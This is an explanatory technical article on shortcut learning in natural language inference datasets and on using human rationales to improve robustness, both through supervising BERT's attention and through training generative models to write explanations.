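# Supervising attention with human rationales for robust natural language inference, compared with training models to write rationales

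## Natural language inference, its shortcuts and the tests for them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. There are three possible labels: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if the premise makes it false, and *neutral* if it does neither. Researchers use NLI as a benchmark because, in principle, it requires little besides understanding the two sentences. But models trained on the standard NLI datasets also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it, such as the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis.

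People who label NLI examples can also explain their choices, and two lines of work try to use these explanations, called rationales, to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier so that its attention, an internal weighting of the input words, falls on the words people cite. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested models that learn to write a rationale along with the label. Both groups aimed for robustness, which here means staying accurate on examples where the shortcut is absent or gives the wrong answer.

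### The task and its two main datasets

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) with about 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write:

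- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

The last pair is a contradiction only under the convention that both sentences describe the same photo. Without it, other pets could be on a couch somewhere else.

SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing. Four more workers relabelled each pair in about a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed in only 58%. A single worker's label matched the majority label 89% of the time, so a model that scores 90% does about as well as a single worker.

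Captions describe concrete scenes, so questions of time, belief and possibility rarely come up in SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, often MNLI) to widen the range. It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Models transfer poorly between the corpora. ESIM, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MultiNLI.

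### How crowd-written hypotheses created shortcuts

In both corpora, the premises came from existing text, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to test whether the workers' wording contained clues to the labels. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), against a baseline of about 35%.

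These shortcuts exist because the workers who wrote the hypotheses found quick recipes. For an entailed sentence they generalised, turning a dog into an "animal" and a beach into "outdoors". For a neutral one they added a detail or a purpose that the premise leaves open. For a contradiction they negated something ("nobody", "no", "never") or wrote that the person was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs. The worked example in the instructions may have primed some of this, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length is also a cue, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or pieces of words) are neutral. The contradiction cues seem to be the strongest. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only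 model's average confidence was 0.84 on its contradiction cues, 0.62 on its neutral ones and 0.58 on its entailment ones.

Another shortcut involves both sentences. Workers often made an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so high word overlap signals entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only model cannot use this cue, so a test that relies on such a model will not detect it.

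Ross and colleagues measured the strength of such links with a z-statistic. Suppose a feature occurs in *n* training examples and a share *p* of them carry a given label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative feature would have a share near *p*₀ = 1/3, and

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

A word found in 900 pairs, 600 of them contradictions, has a z of about 21. Ross and colleagues counted any feature with a z above 2 as a shortcut, which they called an "artifact". In SNLI, "sleeping" has a z of 81 for contradiction and "nobody" has 68. Having at least 80% of the hypothesis's tokens also appear in the premise has a z of 140 for entailment. SNLI has 3,496 such shortcuts, so blocking a handful of known cue words would leave most of them in place.

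An example that contains a shortcut can still be labelled correctly. If the premise says a man wears glasses and the hypothesis says "The man has no glasses", the word "no" is part of why the pair is a contradiction. The problem is relying on "no" without using the premise. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines a spurious feature in causal terms, as one that could be changed without changing whether the label applies. By that standard, the same word can be a shortcut in one pair and evidence in another.

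### Three families of model

Most models in this literature start with pretraining on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples of one task and adjusts all the weights. Model families differ in their pretraining and in what they can output.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a masked language model of the same name. During pretraining, the model learned to recover a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. For NLI, its input is a single sequence containing a [CLS] token, the premise, a separator token and the hypothesis. The final vector at [CLS], which has 768 numbers in the base version, serves as a summary of the pair. Fine-tuning adds one small layer that turns this vector into three label scores. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are later models of the same broad type.

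Encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART use an encoder to read the input in both directions and a decoder to write the output token by token. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 have a single stack of layers in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Both kinds can write a label, such as "contradiction", and then a reason for it.

A BERT classifier outputs three numbers rather than text, so it cannot learn to write rationales in the ordinary way. Supervising attention is possible in principle for any model that uses attention, but it is convenient in BERT because the classifier uses a single token to represent the whole sentence pair. As a result, Stacey and colleagues worked with BERT and DeBERTa, while Ross and colleagues worked with T5, BART and GPT-2, so any comparison of the two methods is partly a comparison of model families.

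### Attention, heads and the [CLS] token

In each layer of these networks, every token's vector becomes a mixture of information from the other tokens. Attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. To compute them for [CLS], the network derives a "query" vector *q* from [CLS] and a "key" vector *k* from every token. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length *d*, gives each token *i* a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

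$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Take the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", a contradiction that Stacey and colleagues use as an illustration. Keep only four tokens, for simplicity, with invented scores:

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| swims | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
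| sleeping | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| full stop | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Here [CLS] gets most of its information from the two words that conflict. If the score of "swims" fell to 0, its weight would drop to 0.08 and the weight of "sleeping" would rise to 0.61, roughly what one might expect of a classifier that makes little use of the premise.

A layer does this several times in parallel, with separate queries and keys, and each parallel unit is an attention head. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so [CLS] has 144 sets of weights, and different heads can serve different functions. By the last layer, the vector at "swims" already contains information from the words around it, so a large weight on that position does not prove that the classifier uses the word "swims".

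### e-SNLI and its two forms of rationale

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added two kinds of human rationale to SNLI. Crowd workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation using those words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The training set has one explanation per pair, and the development and test sets have three.

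The rules for highlighting depended on the label. Workers had to mark at least one word in the premise for an entailment and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis, because Camburu and colleagues wanted to stress that neutrality comes from something the hypothesis adds. This is awkward for anyone fighting hypothesis-only shortcuts, since a third of the highlights never point to the premise. Rationales also don't avoid cue words. The explanation for the swimming dog is that a dog cannot be sleeping while it swims, so the highlights add "swims" but still include "sleeping", one of the strongest shortcuts in the corpus.

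The quality of the explanations is decent but uneven. The researchers first used a script to find explanations that followed an empty template ("Just because … doesn't mean …"), which made up 11% of the data, and sent them back for rewriting. In a sample of 1,000 later graded by hand, the error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailments, where workers often explained only part of the hypothesis or just repeated the premise.

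An early experiment shows why people hoped rationales would help. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict the label and another to write the explanation, both from the hypothesis alone. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, while the second wrote about 7 correct explanations, counting partial credit. A model can often guess the label using a shortcut, but it can seldom write a correct explanation that way. Even so, a model trained to do both may still use the shortcut for the label.

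### The robustness tests

Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set is weak evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the same workers' habits shaped both the training and test data. The tests below break this link between training and test data in different ways. The table gives the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI without rationales. The figures for edited pairs come from Kaushik and colleagues, and the rest from Stacey and colleagues, who averaged over 25 training runs.

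| Test set | Accuracy from guessing | SNLI-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 33% | 89.8% |
| SNLI-hard | 33% | 79.4% |
| MultiNLI matched / mismatched | 33% | 72.3% / 72.5% |
| HANS | 50% | 56.8% |
| ANLI, three rounds | 33% | 31.8% |
| CAD, edited hypothesis | 33% | 74.3% |
| CAD, edited premise | 33% | 54.3% |

SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Ross and colleagues use the same set under the name TEST-HYP. If a model's accuracy drops sharply on this set, the model has been relying partly on cues in the hypothesis alone. The ESIM model, for example, scored 92.6% on the easy part of the test set and 71.3% on the hard part. A tougher version of the test replaces the premise with an uninformative one. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that RoBERTa's accuracy then differed by 23.3 points between easy and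 hard hypotheses, and fell below random guessing on the hard ones. SNLI-hard was not designed to catch the overlap shortcut, which the filtering classifier could not detect because it was given only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that filtering can create new cues. Once the easy contradictions containing "no" are removed, for example, the word appears mostly with the other two labels.

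Transfer to MultiNLI means training on SNLI and testing on MultiNLI. BERT loses about 17 points when tested this way, though much of that loss may come from MultiNLI's new genres and longer premises rather than from shortcuts. MultiNLI's hypotheses also come from the same kind of crowd work, and negation signals contradiction there too, so a model that learned this shortcut on SNLI could still benefit from it. A gain on MultiNLI is therefore evidence of better generalisation but only weak evidence of less reliance on shortcuts.

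HANS goes after word overlap directly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote templates for three nested rules of thumb, each of which predicts entailment and is sometimes wrong:

- Lexical overlap: all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
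- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

The set has 30,000 items, half of them true entailments, and merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". A model that always follows the rules labels every item an entailment and scores 50%. The four models McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, came close to this. They were nearly perfect on the entailments and mostly scored under 10% on the rest. BERT correctly labeled 39% of the non-entailment items that split up a conjunction and none of those that swap subject and object. MultiNLI gave the models little evidence against the overlap rule, since 2,158 of its pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it.

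Separate scores for the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS are more informative than the average. If a model with an average of 56.8% gets every entailment item right, it gets only about 14% of the non-entailment items right. The average can also change because a model has become more likely to answer "non-entailment". *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text shifted the answers strongly towards "non-entailment" but did not improve generalisation to HANS.

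For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a live model would misjudge. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones, and other workers checked that the intended label was correct. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next. The first-round model, a large BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it misjudged. It scores about 29% on the other two rounds, which is below chance. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on ANLI, so a high score is hard to get from the familiar cue words. A low score is harder to interpret, because the passages run to several sentences and many items require background facts or careful tracking of references. A model can fail because it lacks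 those abilities rather than because a shortcut misled it.

Counterfactually edited data (CAD) consists of examples edited as little as possible to change their label. Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to revise either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair so that a different label applied. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors" but contradicts the edited hypothesis "Students are on the soccer field." Editing the premise gives a stricter test, because the hypothesis and its cues stay the same while the correct label changes. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 69.0% on the original pairs to 15.4% on pairs with edited premises, well below chance, since its cues still pointed to the old label. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 90.4% to 54.3%. Because the edits hardly change topic or style, CAD tests more cleanly than MultiNLI whether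 a model uses the premise.

Ross and colleagues used their z-statistics to build two more tests from the SNLI test set. TEST-EASY contains pairs whose shortcut features all point to the correct label, and TEST-HARD contains pairs whose features all point to a wrong one. They left out pairs with both kinds of feature. The gap between a model's accuracies on the two tests estimates how much it relies on these features, which include overlap as well as the single words covered by SNLI-hard. Both tests are small because, with nearly 3,500 features, few pairs have features that all agree. Only 76 easy and 333 hard pairs remain, so each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points.

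### Where things stand in 2026

Current language models can do the task without the shortcuts, but still benefit from them when information is missing. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all nouns from the test items. Systems that answer directly, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), though it was tested on a sample of only 400 items from each. To rule out memorisation, they also had new items written, some in MultiNLI's style and some designed to avoid its cues. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy without nouns on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. They scored 93–98% on the cue-free items when the nouns were left in. New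 data may still contain cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models.

The small classifiers have changed less. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, barely above guessing, while RoBERTa scored 74.5%. They then edited ten suspected shortcuts out of the inputs, one group at a time, to see whether the predictions changed. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Researchers still use these models to study shortcuts, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier research had established which spurious features each one exploits.

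## How supervising attention with human rationales works

Attention supervision trains a classifier to predict the right label and to attend to the words a person cited as the rationale for that label. It adds a training penalty that grows as the classifier's attention moves away from those words. At test time the classifier receives only the premise and the hypothesis, so it can label pairs that have no human rationale.

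### Earlier ways of training on reasons

The idea is older than attention itself. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the phrases in a film review that justified calling it positive or negative. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review without it, then trained a linear classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. If *x* is the word vector of a positive review, *v* that of the copy and *w* the classifier's weights, the extra constraint is

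$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where μ is a margin tuned on held-out data. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The aim was to learn from fewer labelled examples rather than to avoid shortcuts. Highlighting turned out to be fairly cheap: three of the four annotators took only about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it.

Robustness became the aim with Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In their method, an annotator marks the input features that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The penalty is

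$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here *A* is 1 if feature *d* is irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would change the predicted log probabilities. In a toy test, a network could classify tiny images by checking either whether the four corner pixels matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. The network learned the corner rule every time, but when the penalty covered the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

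This penalty shrinks the influence of irrelevant features and does not constrain relevant ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez chose this design because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant feature should be. Attention weights, however, sum to 1, so putting all the attention on the cited words is a definite target.

Several groups used such targets before anyone applied them to NLI at scale. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, learned a mapping from highlights to graded attention weights on tasks with plenty of data, then transferred it to tasks with little. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) used a simpler target, an even split over the highlighted words, in a recurrent network. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used a similar target with BERT, mainly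 to measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps a student model learn to imitate a teacher. Supervising attention with human highlights raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. The gain shrank with more data, which was a reason to doubt that the method would help much on a dataset as large as SNLI.

### From a rationale to a loss

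Stacey and colleagues first give every token *i* in the sentence pair a mark *e*, which is 1 if the token belongs to a cited word and 0 if not. Highlights provide the marks directly. For a free-text explanation, the researchers assign 1 to each input word that also occurs in the explanation, except stop-words such as "a" and "is", which would often match by accident. Highlighted stop-words still get a 1 because an annotator chose them.

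Matching words like this is crude, since it misses a word when the explanation uses a synonym instead. It works as well as it does partly because Camburu and colleagues required e-SNLI workers to reuse at least half of their highlighted words, spelled the same way, in their explanations.

The marks then become a target distribution *d* that sums to 1:

$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

Every highlighted token has the same target attention weight, and every other token has a target of zero. Annotators highlighted about 18% of the words in e-SNLI, according to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), so the targets are concentrated on a small share of the words.

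The attention to be compared with this target is that of the [CLS] token in the last layer. Stacey and colleagues found that supervising earlier layers worked less well. If *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to token *i*, and *H* is the number of supervised heads, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{att}}, \qquad L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(d_i - a_{h,i}\right)^2$$

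The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The attention loss is the squared distance between attention and target, averaged over the supervised heads. The constant λ sets the weight of the attention loss. Stacey and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 1.8 on the validation set and chose 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa.

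### A worked example

In the same example from the paper, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera." and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed." The worker explained the contradiction with "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Apart from stop-words, the explanation shares "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" with the pair. Because "dog" occurs in both sentences, this gives four marked tokens, each with a target of 0.25.

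If each word and full stop is one token, the premise has seven tokens and the hypothesis eight. The [CLS] token and two separators bring the total to 18. The attention weights below are invented to show how the loss behaves.

Suppose first that a head spreads its attention evenly, so that every token gets 1/18. Its squared error is

$$4\left(0.25-\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^2 + 14\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^2 \approx 0.19$$

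Now suppose it puts 0.6 on a full stop and 0.1 on each marked word:

$$4\,(0.25-0.1)^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45$$

The full stop is a realistic choice because Stacey and colleagues found that 14.2% of the attention from [CLS] in ordinary BERT went to punctuation. This may be how a head attends to nothing in particular.

With λ at 1, a penalty of 0.45 is large enough to affect training, since it equals the classification loss of a model that gives the correct label a probability of 64%. The derivative of the penalty is 0.36 with respect to the full stop's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) and −0.09 with respect to the score of each marked word, so a training step lowers the full stop's score and raises those of the marked words. The last layer computes these scores from the output of the layers below, so the step adjusts those layers too.

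Because the targets are equal, a head that puts half its attention on "swims" and half on "sleeping", the two words that conflict, has a squared error of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.19 for uniform attention. "Dog" has the same target as the conflicting words only because the explanation mentions it.

### Combining highlights and free text

Stacey and colleagues average the target distributions from the highlights and the free text. If a worker had highlighted only "swims" and "sleeping" in the example, the highlight target would be 0.5 for each. Averaging this with the free-text target gives 0.375 for each of those words and 0.125 for each "dog", which arguably better describes what matters. The combined target did slightly better than either source alone on the SNLI development set, by about a tenth of a percentage point or less over five random seeds.

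The one exception to the averaging is when a worker highlighted words only in the hypothesis. The target then comes from the free text alone. This covers the neutral pairs, because the e-SNLI rules did not let workers highlight the premise in those pairs. For example, the explanation for one neutral pair is "Just because it is a person does not mean it is a child", which marks "person" in the premise as well as "child" in the hypothesis. Without the exception, a third of the training data would push attention towards the hypothesis, which contains most of the known shortcuts.

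### Choosing which heads to supervise

Supervising all 12 heads of BERT's last layer helped, but supervising only three helped more. Stacey and colleagues attribute this to heads having different functions, which become less varied when all the heads are forced into one pattern.

To choose which attention heads to supervise, they supervised each one alone and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. They then compared supervising the top 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 heads, with five random seeds for each number. This greedy search avoids testing all 4,095 possible subsets, but it can miss the best one, since three heads that do well separately may all be doing the same thing.

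Supervising three heads also changed attention in the layer below, which was not supervised. In that layer, the premise and the separator after it received 31.1% of the attention from [CLS] in ordinary BERT and 54.8% in the model with three supervised heads. Supervising all 12 heads gave almost the same figure, 54.2%.

Pruthi and colleagues instead average the attention of all the heads in the last layer and compare only that average with the target, which is a much looser constraint than supervising each head separately. If four heads each put all their attention on a different marked word, their average matches the target in the dog example exactly and the penalty is zero. Supervised separately, each of the four would have a squared error of 0.75. Averaging thus lets heads specialise without anyone having to pick them, but it does little to control what any single head does.

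*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) learns a weight for each head during training, using a function that can set weights to exactly zero. Only a small subset of heads stays active, much as in the greedy search. The choice of head may not always matter, though. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) supervises a single head in BERT's eighth layer and reports similar results for every head in layers 6 to 11. However, Stacey and colleagues saw clear differences between heads on NLI.

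### A variant with an extra attention layer

Stacey and colleagues also tried leaving BERT's own attention alone and adding a new attention layer on top. Each token's final vector *h* passes through a small network that gives it a score between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum of the scores turns them into weights:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \sigma\big(W_2\tanh(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2\big), \qquad a_i = \frac{\tilde{a}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{a}_k}$$

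The classifier then predicts the label from the weighted average of the token vectors, $c=\sum_i a_i h_i$, instead of from the [CLS] vector. The same squared-error term supervises the weights, with *H* equal to 1.

The extra layer should tie attention more closely to the prediction, because everything the classifier receives passes through the supervised weights. In the original design, the [CLS] vector also carries over information from the layers below. The tie is still loose, since each vector *h* already mixes in information from the rest of the pair. Without supervision, the extra layer did not beat plain BERT, and with supervision it gained a little less than the three supervised heads did.

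### Other losses and targets

The squared error is one of several ways to measure the distance between attention and a rationale. Pruthi and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i d_i \log(d_i/a_i)$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The absolute error, $\sum_i |a_i-d_i|$, is a third option.

Order loss is more permissive. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, designed it for rationales that a word list generates automatically. In the review "Painful to watch, but viewers willing to take a chance will be rewarded", a list of sentiment words marks "Painful", which an expert rated as barely relevant, and misses "but", which the expert rated highly. A target that is equal for marked words and zero for all others would be wrong on both counts. Order loss only requires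 each marked word to outrank every unmarked one:

$$\sum_{i\,\text{marked}}\left(\min\left(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j\,\text{unmarked}} s_j}-1,\;0\right)\right)^2$$

where *s* is a word's importance score. Huang and colleagues computed these scores from gradients, but attention weights fit the formula equally well.

The table applies all four losses to the dog example. The first two rows use the attention patterns from above. In the third, a head puts 0.4 of its attention on each of "swims" and "sleeping", 0.05 on each "dog", and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 14 tokens.

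| Attention pattern | Squared error | Absolute error | KL divergence | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.19 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 on a full stop, 0.1 on each marked word | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 2.78 |
| Mostly on "swims" and "sleeping" | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0 |

Under squared error and order loss, the pattern with heavy attention on the full stop is the worst, because one unmarked token has such a large weight. Under the other two losses, uniform attention is worse, because it puts only 22% of the attention on the marked words, compared with 40% for the full-stop pattern. Order loss is zero for uniform attention, since no unmarked word gets more attention than a marked one. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, suspect that this leniency gives the model too weak a signal.

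No loss has proved best in general. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better than KL divergence for NLI. Joshi and colleagues compared six losses and found that absolute error did best on sentiment data from new sources, but no loss was consistently best on NLI. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested five losses on sentiment, hate-speech and stance classification and also found no clear best. The best λ in their tests varied greatly with the loss and the amount of training data. Joshi and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for every loss, so the differences they found may reflect the strength of supervision as much as the choice of loss.

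That strength also depends on how the marks are turned into a target. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply a softmax to the zeros and ones instead of dividing by their sum. In the dog example, this gives each marked token a target of 0.11 and each of the others 0.04, so more than half of the target attention falls on unmarked tokens. Eilertsen and colleagues compare the attention weights with the raw marks. Four weights that sum to 1 can't all equal 1, so the penalty never reaches zero, but it still favours an even split over the marked tokens.

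A bigger change is to supervise something other than attention. Joshi and colleagues tested "input times gradient", which scores a word by multiplying its input vector by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that vector. Unlike the attention in one layer, this score depends on the whole network, but computing it requires an extra backward pass for each example. When they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, supervising this score worked better than supervising attention with five of the six losses and worse with KL divergence. These results are at best suggestive, because each setting had only three training runs and results varied widely between runs.

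### Why this should make a model more robust

The expectation that attention supervision will reduce reliance on shortcuts depends on three premises:

- People cite the words that make the label correct.
- Attention governs which words the classifier uses.
- The pattern of attention learned from the training data carries over to new data.

Human rationales only partly meet the requirement that people cite the right words. When Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators on film reviews, each annotator's average ranged from about 5 to 11 highlighted phrases per review. Most phrases had some support from another annotator, so people disagreed more about how much to mark than about what was relevant. But in four cases, one person's evidence for a positive verdict overlapped with another's evidence for a negative one. The unmarked text also contained information that helped their classifier.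 Herrewijnen and colleagues add that words informative to a person may not be informative to a model, and vice versa.

In NLI, the cited words can also include shortcuts. In the dog example, the loss rewards attention to "sleeping" just as much as attention to "swims", and it does not specify how to combine the two words. A classifier could attend to both and still predict contradiction from "sleeping" alone. Supervision therefore can't be expected to remove the shortcut, but it may help the model compare the sentences by directing its attention to both.

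Researchers can test whether the cited words matter by replacing them with others. Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, and accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI fell below that of ordinary BERT. Herrewijnen and colleagues, working on other tasks, found that randomly chosen words often helped about as much as human rationales.

The most disputed premise is that attention reflects what the model actually uses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez made their case for constraining explanations conditional on the explanations being faithful in this sense. Attention in the last layer may not be faithful, because the token vectors are already mixtures by then and the [CLS] vector has collected information in 11 earlier layers. A model could move its final attention onto the cited words and keep using the same evidence as before. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation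 Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call this "hacking" the loss, and they found signs of it in sentiment classifiers. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise found little change in SHAP scores, which measure each word's contribution without relying on attention.

It is easier to check whether the pattern carries over to other data. Ferreira and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on short film-review snippets and measured how often a randomly chosen rationale word received more attention than a randomly chosen other word. Chance is 50%. On data from the training source, supervision raised the figure from 35.6% to 78.6%. The effect was weaker but still present on other data, where the figure rose from 51.9% to 69.7% on Yelp reviews and from 70.0% to 74.6% on full-length film reviews.

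However, teaching a model to focus on the words humans consider important does not necessarily make it more accurate. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear link between how closely a model's importance scores matched human rationales and how well it classified new data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also reviews earlier work with discouraging results, including an experiment that used people's eye movements to help models identify what pronouns refer to, mostly without improvement.

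Higher accuracy alone does not confirm the three premises. Any extra term in the loss can act as noise that keeps a model from overfitting, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think this explains most of the improvement they saw. To show that a classifier has become more robust because it uses human rationales, an experiment has to rule out this explanation and find a change in what the classifier relies on.

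## How training a model to write rationales works

A generative model can learn to write a human rationale along with the label, whereas attention supervision turns the rationale into a target for the model's attention weights. The generative model trains on the rationale as written, without anyone converting it into marks on input words, so it also learns from the words that connect them. For example, in "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", the words "cannot" and "while" express the conflict between sleeping and swimming, which an attention target on "sleeping" and "swims" leaves out.

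### Two orders for the label and the rationale

Let *x* be the sentence pair, *y* the label and *r* the rationale. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the human label and rationale together, which splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(y,r\mid x) = p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y) = p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

A label-first model learns p(y|x) and then p(r|x,y), so it picks a label y from the sentence pair x alone and then writes a rationale r to justify it. A rationale-first model learns p(r|x) and then p(y|x,r), so it writes the rationale first and then picks a label based on both the pair and the rationale. Ross and colleagues trained label-first models because earlier work had found that order more accurate after fine-tuning. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) used the rationale-first order in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. Both are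 forms of self-rationalisation, in which one model produces the label and the rationale, whereas a pipeline uses a separate model for each factor.

For the swimming dog, the targets look like this:

| Training format | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Label only | contradiction |
| Label first | contradiction explanation: A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. |
| Rationale first | explanation: A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. answer: contradiction |

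The two factorisations are mathematically equal, so the order would make no difference to a model that had learned the joint probabilities perfectly. The order matters in practice because models are imperfect and because, at test time, they condition on text they generated rather than text a person wrote.

### The training loss

If the target text consists of tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

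Each term in the loss is the same cross-entropy a classifier uses, but over the whole vocabulary instead of three labels. When learning to predict a token, the model receives the preceding human-written tokens, even where its own guesses would have differed. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

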